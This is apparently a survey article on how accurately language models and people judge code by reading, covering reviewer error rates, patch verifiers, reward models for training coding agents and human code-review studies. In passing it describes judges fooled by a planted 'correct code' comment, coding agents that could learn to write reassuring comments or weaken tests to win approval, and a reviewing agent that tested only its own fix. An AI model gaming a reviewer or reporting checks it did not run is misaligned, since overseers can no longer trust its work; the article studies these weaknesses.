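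Reviewers can also break working code. When models rejected programs labelled correct, 17.5% of their fixes failed the tests or did not run. Among programs that still counted as correct after the hand checks, the share was 28.9% (35 of 121 fixes). But some fixes that changed a program's behaviour were improvements. Farrag compared original and fixed Python programs on generated inputs and found 82 cases with different outputs. The requirement allowed the input in 64 of these cases, and it supported the fixed program's output in 57 and the original program's output in two.

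Suppose a developer submits 100 programs and 10 are buggy. Using the corrected labels, Farrag estimates that a short prompt asking only for a verdict and a longer one also asking for an explanation and fix would each catch 9.9 of the 10. The short prompt would also reject 3.3 correct programs, while the longer one would reject 5.3 but supply 9.2 working repairs. Even at these low error rates, about a third of the longer prompt's rejections would be mistakes. An automatic gate that uses only the verdict would do better with the short prompt. A developer who reads the explanations may prefer the longer one, though nobody has timed whether the repairs save more work than the false alarms create.

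Many requirements include example inputs and expected outputs, so Farrag also ran the program on these and showed the models the results. False rejection fell by only 1.5 percentage points. With the corrected labels it fell by 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. The examples mostly show ordinary inputs, while the disputes often concerned very large integers, negative numbers or unusual text, so passing the examples did not resolve many of the objections.

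Being allowed to run code did not guarantee a useful test either. A coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed 300 of the Python programs and could run any code. It accepted none of the buggy programs, but it rejected 18.2% of those labelled correct, about twice the average rate for the six models that only read the programs. It ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so those runs could not show that the original was broken.

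### Harder programs and smaller reviewers

The programs in Farrag's study are mostly simple exercises. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead used contest problems, with right and wrong answers collected from strong models of the time, whose mistakes tend to be subtle. Each of the 26 models tested as judges had to pick the right answer from pairs of one right and one wrong, so guessing would score 50%. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 82%. It scored 62% on the hardest code-writing items, but the paper defined "hard" by how many leading models misjudged an item, so the low score is partly a result of that definition. Judges that answered without extended reasoning mostly scored below 60%.

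Picking the better of two programs is also easier than judging one alone. When Jiang and colleagues asked ten models to score each program separately from one to five, about half of the pairs tied.

These judges are more than a year old, but a newer paper, *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), suggests that contest programs are still difficult to judge. Its model judged submissions to the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests and tried to find an input that makes a wrong program fail. The model could run code in a sandbox, so it was not judging by reading alone. Training raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 71.4% to 87.4%, and the share of wrong programs for which it found a failing input from 41% to 63%.

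Companies that can't afford a large reviewer may want a small one. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, trained models with fewer than five billion parameters to judge Java functions, and compared their verdicts with test results. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

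Here *p*ₒ is the share of verdicts that match the tests, and *p*ₑ is the share that would match if the reviewer assigned the same numbers of approvals and rejections at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model that Crupi and colleagues used for comparison, correctly judged 77% of the wrong functions and 84% of the right ones. About 70% of the functions were wrong, so its verdicts matched the test results about 79% of the time. A reviewer that called the same share of functions wrong, but picked them at random, would match the results about 53% of the time. Kappa is then (0.79 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.55, close to the reported 0.54.

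Training raised the score of the best small model, Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, from 0.35 to 0.57. No model exceeded 0.60, the top of the range usually called "moderate". Training made the small models stricter. Llama 3.2 3B approved 48% of wrong functions before training and 8% after, but it also rejected more of the right ones.

A small reviewer would be more useful if people could tell which of its verdicts were likely to be wrong. Crupi and colleagues kept only the verdicts in which the trained Llama model had at least 90% confidence. More than 80% of the remaining approvals and about 90% of the remaining rejections were right, but a quarter of the functions got no verdict. This result may not carry over to other kinds of code. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, looked for signs inside two open models that a one-word verdict was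 trustworthy, including the model's own confidence. None was reliable on both contest problems and practical tasks that use software libraries.

### Comments, names and wording

A program's comments and variable names have no effect on what it does, but they can change a model's verdict. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 2,000 human-written contest programs in five languages, half of them wrong, and altered them without changing their behaviour. Adding the comment "correct code" to Java programs raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false acceptance rate from 15% to 35%. Replacing the variable names in C++ programs with strings of 24 random letters raised the model's rate on those programs from 21% to 33%. A comment that described the wrong task instead raised GPT-4o's false rejection rate on Java programs from about 13% to 40%.

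A judge's accuracy also depends on the instructions around the code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) changed only the judge's prompt. A distracting cue lowered one GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77% to 63% when it had to choose between two unit tests. Jiang and colleagues found that swapping the order of the candidates changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was fairly steady.

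Moon and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool. A coding model trained to get approval from a reviewer with this weakness could learn to write reassuring comments.

### Conventions that the code does not state

Farrag's reviewers always had a written requirement. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) asked models to find a planted bug without one, using only the function. The experiments were very small, each with five functions that every model read five times.

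The first five bugs were textbook errors, such as a binary search that stops at the wrong point and a leap-year rule that omits the exception for century years. Claude found all five on every reading. The second set broke conventions of a particular trade. Claude always found three of these, but their code contained hints, such as a fixed 365-day year in an insurance calculation. It found a fourth, about the valuation of start-up shares, on four readings out of five. It never found the last, in a function that interpolated interest rates linearly between two dates, where bond traders interpolate logarithmically. The code was tidy and did what it appeared to do. On all five readings, Claude instead questioned whether the data were sorted and declared the function correct.

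Zietsman discarded an earlier run because the functions' documentation stated the conventions, so the model only had to compare the code with the text above it.

The reviewers in the third experiment were Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q, which also runs on a Claude model. One function calculated how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry, but it swapped the times for jet and piston aircraft. Only Gemini caught the swap, and it did so every time. Claude stated the swapped numbers as the official rule on all five readings. Another function broke the medical coding rule that a code for the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis. All four reviewers missed this error on every reading.

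Small clues in the code made a large difference. Amazon Q always caught a bug in the start time of the natural gas trading day. After Zietsman deleted an unused line that imported a tool for working with time differences, Q caught the bug in only two of five readings.

Zietsman chose the bugs to test the idea that models miss unwritten conventions, so the experiments can't show how common such bugs are in ordinary code. The models also saw only buggy functions, so the experiments don't measure how often a model would report a bug in a correct one.

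## Models judging changes to large codebases by reading

A short function with a clear requirement gives a reviewer nearly everything she needs. A patch may change only a few lines in a codebase of thousands of files, and what those lines do depends on code that the patch doesn't show. In Ugare and Chandra's Django example, the model that mistook a `format` function in the same file for Python's own was comparing these two ways to print the last two digits of a year before 1000:

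```
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]    # patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)       # patch 2
```

Patch 1 pads the year to four digits and keeps the last two. Patch 2 takes the remainder after dividing the year by 100 and pads it to two digits. Both seem to give 76 for the year 476, but only Patch 2 works. Patch 1 calls `format`, and Python looks for that name in the current function and then in the file before it checks its built-in functions. It therefore calls Django's `format` with the number 476, which has no day or month to read, and the program crashes. A reviewer can't discover this from the changed lines.

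A patch can also be wrong because of what it leaves out. In another pair, one patch omitted a change to the code that handles user sessions. The model missed that the repository had session tests, which would fail without that change.

### Comparing patches with a certificate

Ugare and Chandra ask whether two patches for the same issue are "equivalent modulo tests". If *T* is the repository's test suite, patches *p* and *q* are equivalent when

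result(*t*, *p*) = result(*t*, *q*) for every test *t* in *T*.

The suite contains the tests that came with the official fix and the older ones. Two patches can count as equivalent even if they behave differently on inputs that no test covers. A patch equivalent to the official fix is correct by this standard, so comparing the two is also a way to check the patch.

Before answering, the reviewing model must fill in a certificate, a structured argument with fixed fields:

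| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Definitions | The meaning of "equivalent", and a rule that only the existing tests count (the template supplies both) |
| Premises | The files each patch changes, how it changes them, and what the tests check |
| Test analysis | For each new test, a prediction of pass or fail under each patch, a trace of the code as the reason, and whether the two results match. The model does the same for older tests that the patches might affect differently |
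| Edge cases | How each patch handles the unusual inputs that the tests actually use |
| Counterexample | For "not equivalent", a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. For "equivalent", an argument that no such test exists |
| Conclusion | The predicted results for both patches, and a yes or no that follows from the definition |

The model can still write something false in any field of the template. But the template calls for a trace, which makes it harder for the model to assume what `format` does without checking. In the Django case, the model looked up the function and found the crash.

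Ugare and Chandra tested the certificate on 170 pairs of patches chosen to be hard, including pairs that looked alike but got different test results. Claude Opus 4.5, which could read the tests, was right 88.8% of the time with the certificate and 78.2% without it, but used almost three times as many steps with it. Most of the gain came from equivalent pairs, where accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0%. On pairs that were not equivalent, accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 82.9%. Even with the certificate, the model missed about one difference in six, usually because it had not followed every relevant path through the code or had overlooked an assertion in a test.

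### How much the official fix and the tests give away

In a second experiment, the reviewer compared 200 patches by a coding agent, half of them correct, with the official fixes. The reviewer could also read the new tests used to help decide which patches were correct. With the certificate, Opus 4.5 was right 93.0% of the time and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 91.5% of the time.

Seeing the official fix makes a patch much easier to judge. A simple program that measures text similarity got 73% right by approving the patches most similar to the fix, though Ugare and Chandra chose the cut-off that worked best on these same 200 patches. Opus got 86.0% right from the issue and the two patches alone. Letting it explore the repository added one percentage point, and the certificate added six more. The test code also helps, because reviewers can see from it which inputs matter. Someone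 reviewing new work has no official fix, and often no tests for the new behaviour.

Even with this help, Opus made three kinds of errors. It sometimes assumed what a function did instead of tracing it as instructed. When the code called an outside library whose source wasn't available, Opus guessed what the function did from its name. It also noticed some real differences between patches but wrongly decided that they wouldn't affect the tests.

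A certificate can also make a wrong answer look well supported. Ugare and Chandra used a similar template for 15 questions about code. It raised Opus's score from 78.3% to 87.0% but hardly changed Sonnet's. One question asked whether a program needed its check for a missing build directory. Opus traced five functions, found a way for the directory to be missing, and wrongly answered yes because it had overlooked later code that already handled the problem.

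Ugare and Chandra say they will go on to patches without tests, but their paper moves to locating bugs and never reports that result. The closest evidence comes from *Agentic Interpretation*, in which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) withheld the official fix but let the reviewer read the tests. They used repositories newer than the models so that a model could not remember the fix. The reviewer judged 128 patches from SWE-bench-Live and 200 from DeepSWE, where the typical solution is more than 800 lines long. Half the patches in each set were wrong.

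With Ugare and Chandra's certificate, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 69% of the time on both sets. Two weaker models, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5, did about as well as chance, and a third rarely reached a verdict. The published scores imply that Opus caught 28 of the 64 wrong patches in the first set and 43 of the 100 in the second, a false acceptance rate of about 57% if reviews without a verdict count as mistakes. It wrongly rejected 4 of 64 correct patches in the first set and 5 of 100 in the second. GLM-5 caught 3 of the 100 wrong DeepSWE patches.

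The missing fix doesn't explain the whole drop from 93% to 69%, because these patches were also harder to tell apart. Most of the SWE-bench-Live issues had both passing and failing submissions, and each DeepSWE pair came from the same agent working on the same task.

Reviewers miss a similar share of wrong patches even when they can run code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 Django patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They classed 55 of the patches as wrong after running stronger tests and checking every label. The models could write and run their own tests, but they did not see the official fix or the tests behind the labels. Opus 5.5 approved 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. At high effort, Sonnet approved 49% and Haiku 51%. Across all settings, the three models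 rejected about 9% of the correct patches.

Some of those approvals may be defensible, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. The wrong patches had also already passed one set of tests, so they were harder to catch than ordinary mistakes. But a reviewer that works after the tests have run will mostly see patches like these. By Shen and colleagues' count, the stronger tests reject about one in six of the Django patches that pass the benchmark.

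### Enforcing the certificate

Nothing stops a model from filling in Ugare and Chandra's certificate carelessly. In AGINT, a system built by He and colleagues, the model proposes entries for the certificate, and an ordinary program accepts only those that follow its rules. For each test it examines, the model must predict a pass or a fail and cite a file and line that exist. The program blocks the model from approving a patch if it has predicted a failure in any entry.

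Approving a patch also takes more work than rejecting one. Before either verdict, the model must make the strongest case for the opposite one. To approve, it must also recheck the test it is least sure about and account for the tests it didn't trace. He and colleagues require this extra work because approval is so easy to assert. They also consider a wrong approval worse than a wrong rejection in training, because an agent can learn to exploit wrong approvals.

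This helped GLM-5 considerably on SWE-bench-Live, where it caught about 28 of the 64 wrong patches, up from 11 with Ugare and Chandra's certificate, though its false rejections rose from 7 to about 12. Opus 4.8 caught about 35 wrong patches, up from 28, but its false rejections rose from 4 to about 9. Its accuracy rose only from 69% to 71%, and He and colleagues claim no effect for it. On DeepSWE, GLM-5's accuracy remained at chance level. The AGINT figures are averages of three runs, while each comparison figure comes from a single run.

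The program can confirm that a cited line exists but not that the line supports the model's claim. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues let AGINT run code so it could test the model's claims. They gave GLM-5 142 faulty Java programs and a repaired copy of each, and asked it to trigger the fault at a marked line. The model succeeded on every faulty program. It also proposed ways to trigger the fault in 138 of the repaired copies, but none worked when AGINT ran them.

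### Picking the best of several patches

Developers can have an agent attempt the same issue many times and use a verifier to choose which patch to keep. The verifier only needs to rank a correct patch first, even if it misjudges others. Several groups have used this setup to compare reading patches with testing them.

*R2E-Gym* (2025) compared two ways of choosing among 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. One verifier used tests, including new ones that a model wrote for each issue. It kept the patches that did best on the repository's existing tests, then chose the one that passed the most new tests. The other verifier read each patch together with the agent's log. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the issues. Choosing by tests raised this to 43.7%, and choosing by reading raised it to 42.8%. A perfect chooser would have reached 64.4%.

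The two verifiers had different weaknesses. For most issues, fewer than a fifth of the new tests gave different results for the leading correct and incorrect patches, so the test-based verifier often scored them equally. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, or contained errors that made them fail even on the official fix. On a few issues, up to a tenth of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. The reading verifier relied on the agent's commentary. When it was given only the patches, its choices solved 37.6% of the issues, about three points more than a single attempt.

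*R2E-Gym* then combined the two methods. The combined verifier kept the patches that the reader scored highest, ranked those by the number of tests they passed, and used the reader's score to break ties. This solved 51.0% of the issues, over seven percentage points more than either method alone. Filtering by the reader's score first also limited the damage from misleading tests, because it often removed bad patches that happened to pass them.

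Raghavendra and colleagues kept the agent's commentary away from the reader and gave it knowledge of the codebase instead. One model explores the repository and writes a checklist for the issue before seeing any of the patches. The items cover whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether they meet the issue's requirements, whether the patch avoids cheating (for example by weakening tests), and whether the code should behave as intended when it runs. A second model then marks each item as met (*s* = 1) or not met (*s* = 0). Each item has a weight *w* from 1 to 3, and the patch's score is

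*S* = Σ *wᵢ sᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Neither model saw the official fix or the hidden tests. Using the checklist to select patches worked better than using tests written by the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Patches selected with the checklist solved 40.6% of issues with one coding agent and 54.2% with another, compared with 37.1% and 50.2% when a model judged each patch directly without exploring the codebase.

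Shum and colleagues trained a verifier called SWE-RM to read the agent's full log. Earlier verifiers could typically read only 32,000 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words). The logs are so long that this limit would have let SWE-RM score only one attempt in eight. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved in each of the three projects.

| Project and coding agent | Attempts | Single attempt | Chosen by model-written tests | Chosen by reading | Reader sees the agent's log |
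|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R2E-Gym*, 32B agent | 26 | 34.4% | 43.7% | 42.8% | Yes |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6% | 33.6% | 40.6% | No |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16 | 39.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% | No |
| Shum and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 32 | 51.6% | 54.6% | 62.0% | Yes |
| Shum and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Max | 32 | 67.0% | 67.6% | 74.6% | Yes |

The later readers beat the tests by five to seven points, but models wrote those tests for the purpose. The developers' own tests would do best by definition, because they determine which patches count as correct. Raghavendra and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence for reading alone, since an agent's log can contain test results.

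A verifier has less room to improve results on this benchmark when the agents are stronger. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three attempts at each issue, one each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Its choices solved 78.2% of the issues. Always choosing Opus's attempt would have solved 76.8%, and choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have solved 84.4%.

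### Using a reader's scores for training

A verifier that picks patches well can still be a bad source of rewards. Shum and colleagues tested two verifiers that improved an agent's results by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used only to pick the best attempt. When the same two verifiers supplied the rewards for training, one of them made training collapse.

The difference comes from how training uses the scores. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the agent makes several attempts at the same issue, and training reinforces attempt *i* according to its advantage:

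*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *r̄*) / *σ*

Here *rᵢ* is the attempt's reward, *r̄* is the average reward for that issue, and *σ* is the standard deviation. If every attempt is wrong, a verifier used only to pick patches can do no harm, because there is no right patch to miss. But when its scores are used as rewards, any differences between them will put some wrong attempts above average, and training will make the agent more likely to repeat those attempts.

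So a verifier used for training has to separate correct from incorrect attempts across all the attempts it scores. Shum and colleagues measure this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The two verifiers' AUCs differed by almost 0.1. The one with the lower AUC often gave high scores to failed attempts and low scores to successful ones, and was also poorly calibrated. Calibration matters because the agent learns from the size of the reward as well as the ranking, so an inflated score can reinforce a bad attempt too strongly. Since the same verifier was worse on both measures, the experiment can't show which problem caused the collapse.

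More training data improved calibration. A verifier trained on 500 examples had an expected calibration error of 0.481, about seven times the error of one trained on 100,000.

Shum and colleagues then used SWE-RM to train a coding agent, both alone and together with tests. In the combined version, an attempt that passed the tests earned 1 plus SWE-RM's score, a failed one earned only the score, and an unfinished one earned the score minus 0.5. This agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified issues, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. With SWE-RM alone, the agent learned faster at first but improved less later. On four other benchmarks, its results were within about a point of those from training on tests alone. The badly calibrated verifier produced much weaker agents, which solved 21.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 33.0% for SWE-RM alone.

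In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on scores from a verifier that reads code, without running any tests during that training. The verifier gets the issue, the official fix and the agent's patch. It writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else it might break, and sends helper models to search the repository for answers. It then estimates the probability that the patch is correct. In one case, a correct patch for the plotting library Matplotlib looked quite different from the official fix. An earlier verifier scored it 0.035. Dockerless scored it 0.996 after checking that the change reached both axes of the plot.

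On SWE-bench Verified, Dockerless had an AUC of 0.81, and GPT-5.4 used as a judge had 0.76. On Multi-SWE-bench Flash, Dockerless had 0.72 and GPT-5.4 had 0.60. Searching the repository accounts for about half of Dockerless's lead on SWE-bench Verified, since it still scored 0.78 there with no questions.

The agent trained on Dockerless's scores performed almost as well as one trained on real test results:

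| Benchmark | Before this training | Trained on Dockerless | Trained on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.6% | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 47.7% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 35.3% | 35.2% | 35.7% |

These results are less impressive than they look, because training on the tests themselves added at most 3.6 points. On SWE-bench Pro, neither kind of training made much difference. Zeng and colleagues also relied on tests to train Dockerless itself. They trained it on patches for 3,700 issues and kept only the examples in which its teacher's verdict matched the test results. Because Dockerless needs an official fix, it is better suited to training on issues that people have already solved than to reviewing new work.

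### Giving the reviewer test results

If a reviewer can't run the tests, someone else can run them and pass on the results. How much this helps seems to depend on how reliable those results are.

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) shows the same Django patch to a small model, Llama 8B, with different kinds of evidence. The patch checks whether a value is `in (True, False)`. Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the check wrongly lets 1 through. When the model saw only the issue and the patch, it approved the patch in all five votes. A reader who knows how Python compares these values can spot the bug, although the paper describes it as invisible without running the code.

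The model then got a packet of unchecked notes and rejected the patch in all five votes. The notes mentioned the problem with 0 and 1, but they also contained warnings that could apply to good patches, such as that the patch changed a test file. With notes of this kind, the same model rejected 75.5% of acceptable patches, so its correct verdict here is little evidence of good judgement.

Official test results are more useful than unchecked evidence. Farrag describes an experiment in which Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced unchecked evidence with official results. Five of the six reviewers then rejected fewer acceptable patches. Two judged every patch correctly, but the other four still made mistakes. This is close to a best case, because the official tests usually determine which patches count as correct.

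Just telling a reviewer that the tests passed may not be enough. Farrag also cites an experiment by Zhan and colleagues (2026) in which this statement had no significant effect on the verdicts of two model judges. This may be because the statement gives no details about which tests ran or what they covered.

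## People judging code by reading

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) had 74 people look for faults in small programs by reading the code and by testing it. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment many times. Thirty-two of the participants were professionals from NASA and one of its contractors, who wrote ground software for satellites and had ten years' experience on average. The other 42 were advanced students at the University of Maryland, who took part in two groups a year apart.

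The four programs were a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list operations and a bibliographic database. They ran from 145 to 365 lines and had 34 faults between them. The 19 faults in the list operations and the database were mistakes that the programmers had really made, while the other two programs had a mixture of real and planted ones. Each person worked on three programs and used a different method for each:

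- Readers got the code and the specification. They worked out what each small block did, combined these into a description of the whole program, and compared that with the specification.
- Functional testers got the specification and could run the program, but did not see the code.
- Structural testers got the code and wrote tests that together ran every statement. Only then did they get the specification, to check the outputs against it.

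The table shows the average number of faults that each group found per program.

| Group | Reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 professionals | 5.09 | 4.47 | 3.25 |
| 29 students | 4.10 | 4.45 | 3.28 |
| 13 students | 3.00 | 3.77 | 3.08 |

The professionals found the most faults by reading, although they mostly used functional testing in their own work. Based on the published averages, they found roughly 60% of a program's faults by reading, 50% by functional testing and 39% by structural testing. Reading was also faster, at 3.3 faults an hour compared with about 1.8 for either kind of testing. The larger student group did about equally well with reading and functional testing, and the differences in the smaller group were not statistically significant.

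Some faults are easier to find by reading than by testing. The text formatter, for example, fills its empty input buffer with the letter z, so it ignores any real line that begins with z. A reader can see the z in the code, but a tester would find the fault only if they happened to try such a line. Basili and Selby called this an interface fault, meaning that one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about something outside it. Across all three groups, readers found nearly half of the interface faults, functional testers about 31% and structural testers about a quarter. Functional testers did better on control faults, where the program takes the wrong path, finding two-thirds of them compared with 43% for readers.

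Testers also overlooked visible failures. Their tests exposed about 68% of the faults, but they reported only about 70% of those.

The professionals thought they had found 75% of the faults but had found 50%. Code readers estimated their own results most accurately, with a correlation of 0.79 between estimate and result. Functional testers' estimates were unrelated to their results, yet the professionals preferred functional testing because they believed it worked best.

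These detection rates may not carry over to ordinary review. The code had no comments, which made it harder to read, but the professionals spent almost three hours on each program, probably far longer than most reviewers spend on a patch of that size. Detection also varied widely between programs. Averaged over all three methods, the professionals found about 75% of the faults in the list operations but only 28% of those in the database, the longest program.

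### Replications with students

In later experiments with students, testing did better than reading. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues ran a version of the experiment eight times in Spain and Uruguay (*Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, 2012). They used three C programs of 146 to 209 lines with seven faults each, and six of the eight runs included reading. On average, reading found 47% of the faults. Tests based on the specification scored 79%, and tests designed to cover every branch of the code scored 78%.

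But the scoring favored testers. They got credit for writing a test that would expose a fault, even if they didn't notice the failure, while readers had to report the fault. If these testers had overlooked as many visible failures as Basili and Selby's did, their scores would have fallen to about 55%. This rough calculation combines two different experiments, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from the scoring.

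Reading was also less predictable. It did nearly as well as testing on one program and much worse on the other two, even though one of those two closely resembled the first. Juristo and colleagues could not explain the difference but suspect that the faults planted in the first program happened to be easier to spot. Basili and Selby found little sign among their professionals that experience helped readers more than it helped testers, so experience may not explain why professionals did better by reading and students did not.

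Both experiments counted the faults that people found but not the ones they imagined, so the results give some idea of how often people accept faulty code but not of how often they reject code that works.

### Security flaws and everyday review

An insecure program usually does what its author intended until someone attacks it, so a reviewer has to think of the attack. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests they differed partly in how readily they reported a problem.

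Braz and colleagues tested whether reviewers miss such flaws because they aren't looking for them. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), they asked 146 people to review code that did not check its input safely. Many who missed the flaw at first found it after being warned that the code contained a vulnerability, but 60 still could not find it. In *Less is More* (2022), a similar experiment with 150 people, asking reviewers to concentrate on security raised their chances of finding a vulnerability about eightfold. Adding a security checklist made no significant further difference, even when it was tailored to the flaws in the code.

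A reviewer's detection rate depends heavily on what she is looking for, and in everyday review that is often something other than bugs. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird found that developers and managers at Microsoft gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But only a small share of the review comments concerned defects, and those were mostly minor, local logic errors. Reviews did more to improve the code's style and structure, spread knowledge of it, and keep the team aware of changes. Those benefits may give a team good reason to keep reviewing code even if its reviewers miss many bugs.

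### Reviewing code written by AI

Recent research on AI-written code has measured how people read it more often than how well they find mistakes in it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment on whether programmers read code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. Working Python programmers reviewed four files of about 77 lines each. The files came from open-source projects and dated from before October 2021, to ensure that people had written all the code. For some participants, the researchers labelled certain passages as AI-generated. The label made reviewers take more time but did not change how closely they scrutinised the code. Because the code was human-written, the experiment isolates the effect of the label but can't show whether people are better or worse at finding the mistakes that models make.

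Developers' accounts of how carefully they read vary widely. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR followed experienced developers working on open-source projects with and without AI tools. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the tool's suggestions, and all said they had to modify AI-generated code. On 44 issues with usable screen recordings, when they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

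The 116 developers surveyed in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) seem to read less carefully. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line before running the code. At least once, 99% had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, though most programmers could say the same of a colleague's code. More tellingly, developers who often accepted code because it looked right also reported more subtle bugs (a correlation of 0.66). More experienced developers said they read more carefully, but that correlation was only 0.27. These results are all self-reported, and developers who rarely look closely may not know how many bugs they missed.

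Many people check AI-written code by running it instead of studying it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), over half of the scientists who described how they checked such code said they ran it. Scientists with less than about four years of programming experience had more confidence in the AI than in themselves, while more experienced scientists had more confidence in themselves. The people who trust the AI most may therefore be the least able to catch its mistakes by reading.

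*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub and found that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual figure for human-written pull requests. But for 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Whether agents' code gets more independent review than people's code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

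Agarwal and colleagues also used a language model to help sort 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review. Some developers complain that agents write code faster than people can review it, or that poor AI contributions are overwhelming open-source maintainers. Others argue that human review is no longer necessary because AI reviewers can take over. Some worry that developers who stop reviewing will stop understanding their own software. The collection shows what developers are arguing about, but it over-represents enthusiasts and companies with products to sell.

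### Critiques written by models

Another model can help by pointing out possible faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques of code, partly using programs into which people had deliberately inserted bugs. The model caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who used its critiques caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so their main contribution was to filter out its false alarms. Farrag notes another finding from this work, that longer critiques can include more invented defects or give too much space to trivial ones.

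Those critics date from 2024, and current models miss very few known bugs in short programs. Later work has looked more at how models' comments compare with people's. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 pull requests from Java and Python projects with 447 comments in which human reviewers had suggested specific improvements to the same pull requests. ChatGPT made only 10% of the human reviewers' suggestions. It also raised many issues that they had not, and about 40% of these were meaningful. A person who used the model as a second reviewer would have got some useful new comments, but would have had to read more bad ones than good ones. The comments were about general code quality, so the figures don't measure how well either reviewer finds bugs.

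Farrag cites a study by Lin and colleagues (2026) of open-source projects, where developers rejected most of the AI agents' review comments. Some of those comments may have been correct but not worth acting on.

AI help seems to make reviews quicker. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut the average time to review a pull request by 23%. Without a count of missed bugs, we can't tell whether reviewers were faster because the assistant helped them or because they read less carefully.

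### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Reading can also catch what tests miss. In METR's study, maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects, reviewed AI patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They judged almost entirely by reading and would have rejected about half of these patches. METR showed them the patches on GitHub, in a copy of each project as it stood when the issue was open. The automatic tests and style checks no longer worked on these old versions, so METR instead told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests.

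After the adjustment for noise, the share of issues that the AI agents solved was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches, so METR checked whether their strictness alone explained the gap. It applied a more lenient standard, counting a patch as good enough if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the AI agents' scores were still only about half their test scores.

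The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches included poor code quality, which automated tests can't usually detect. Their other reasons were that a patch broke other code or did not fix the issue. Running the code could have settled whether those reasons were correct, but METR reports no such check, so some of these rejections may be mistakes. They are still plausible as a group, because about one in six of the Django patches that had passed the same benchmark failed Shen and colleagues' stronger tests.

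METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. In this small sample, the tests were much more likely to pass a patch that a maintainer would refuse than to fail one that a maintainer would accept.

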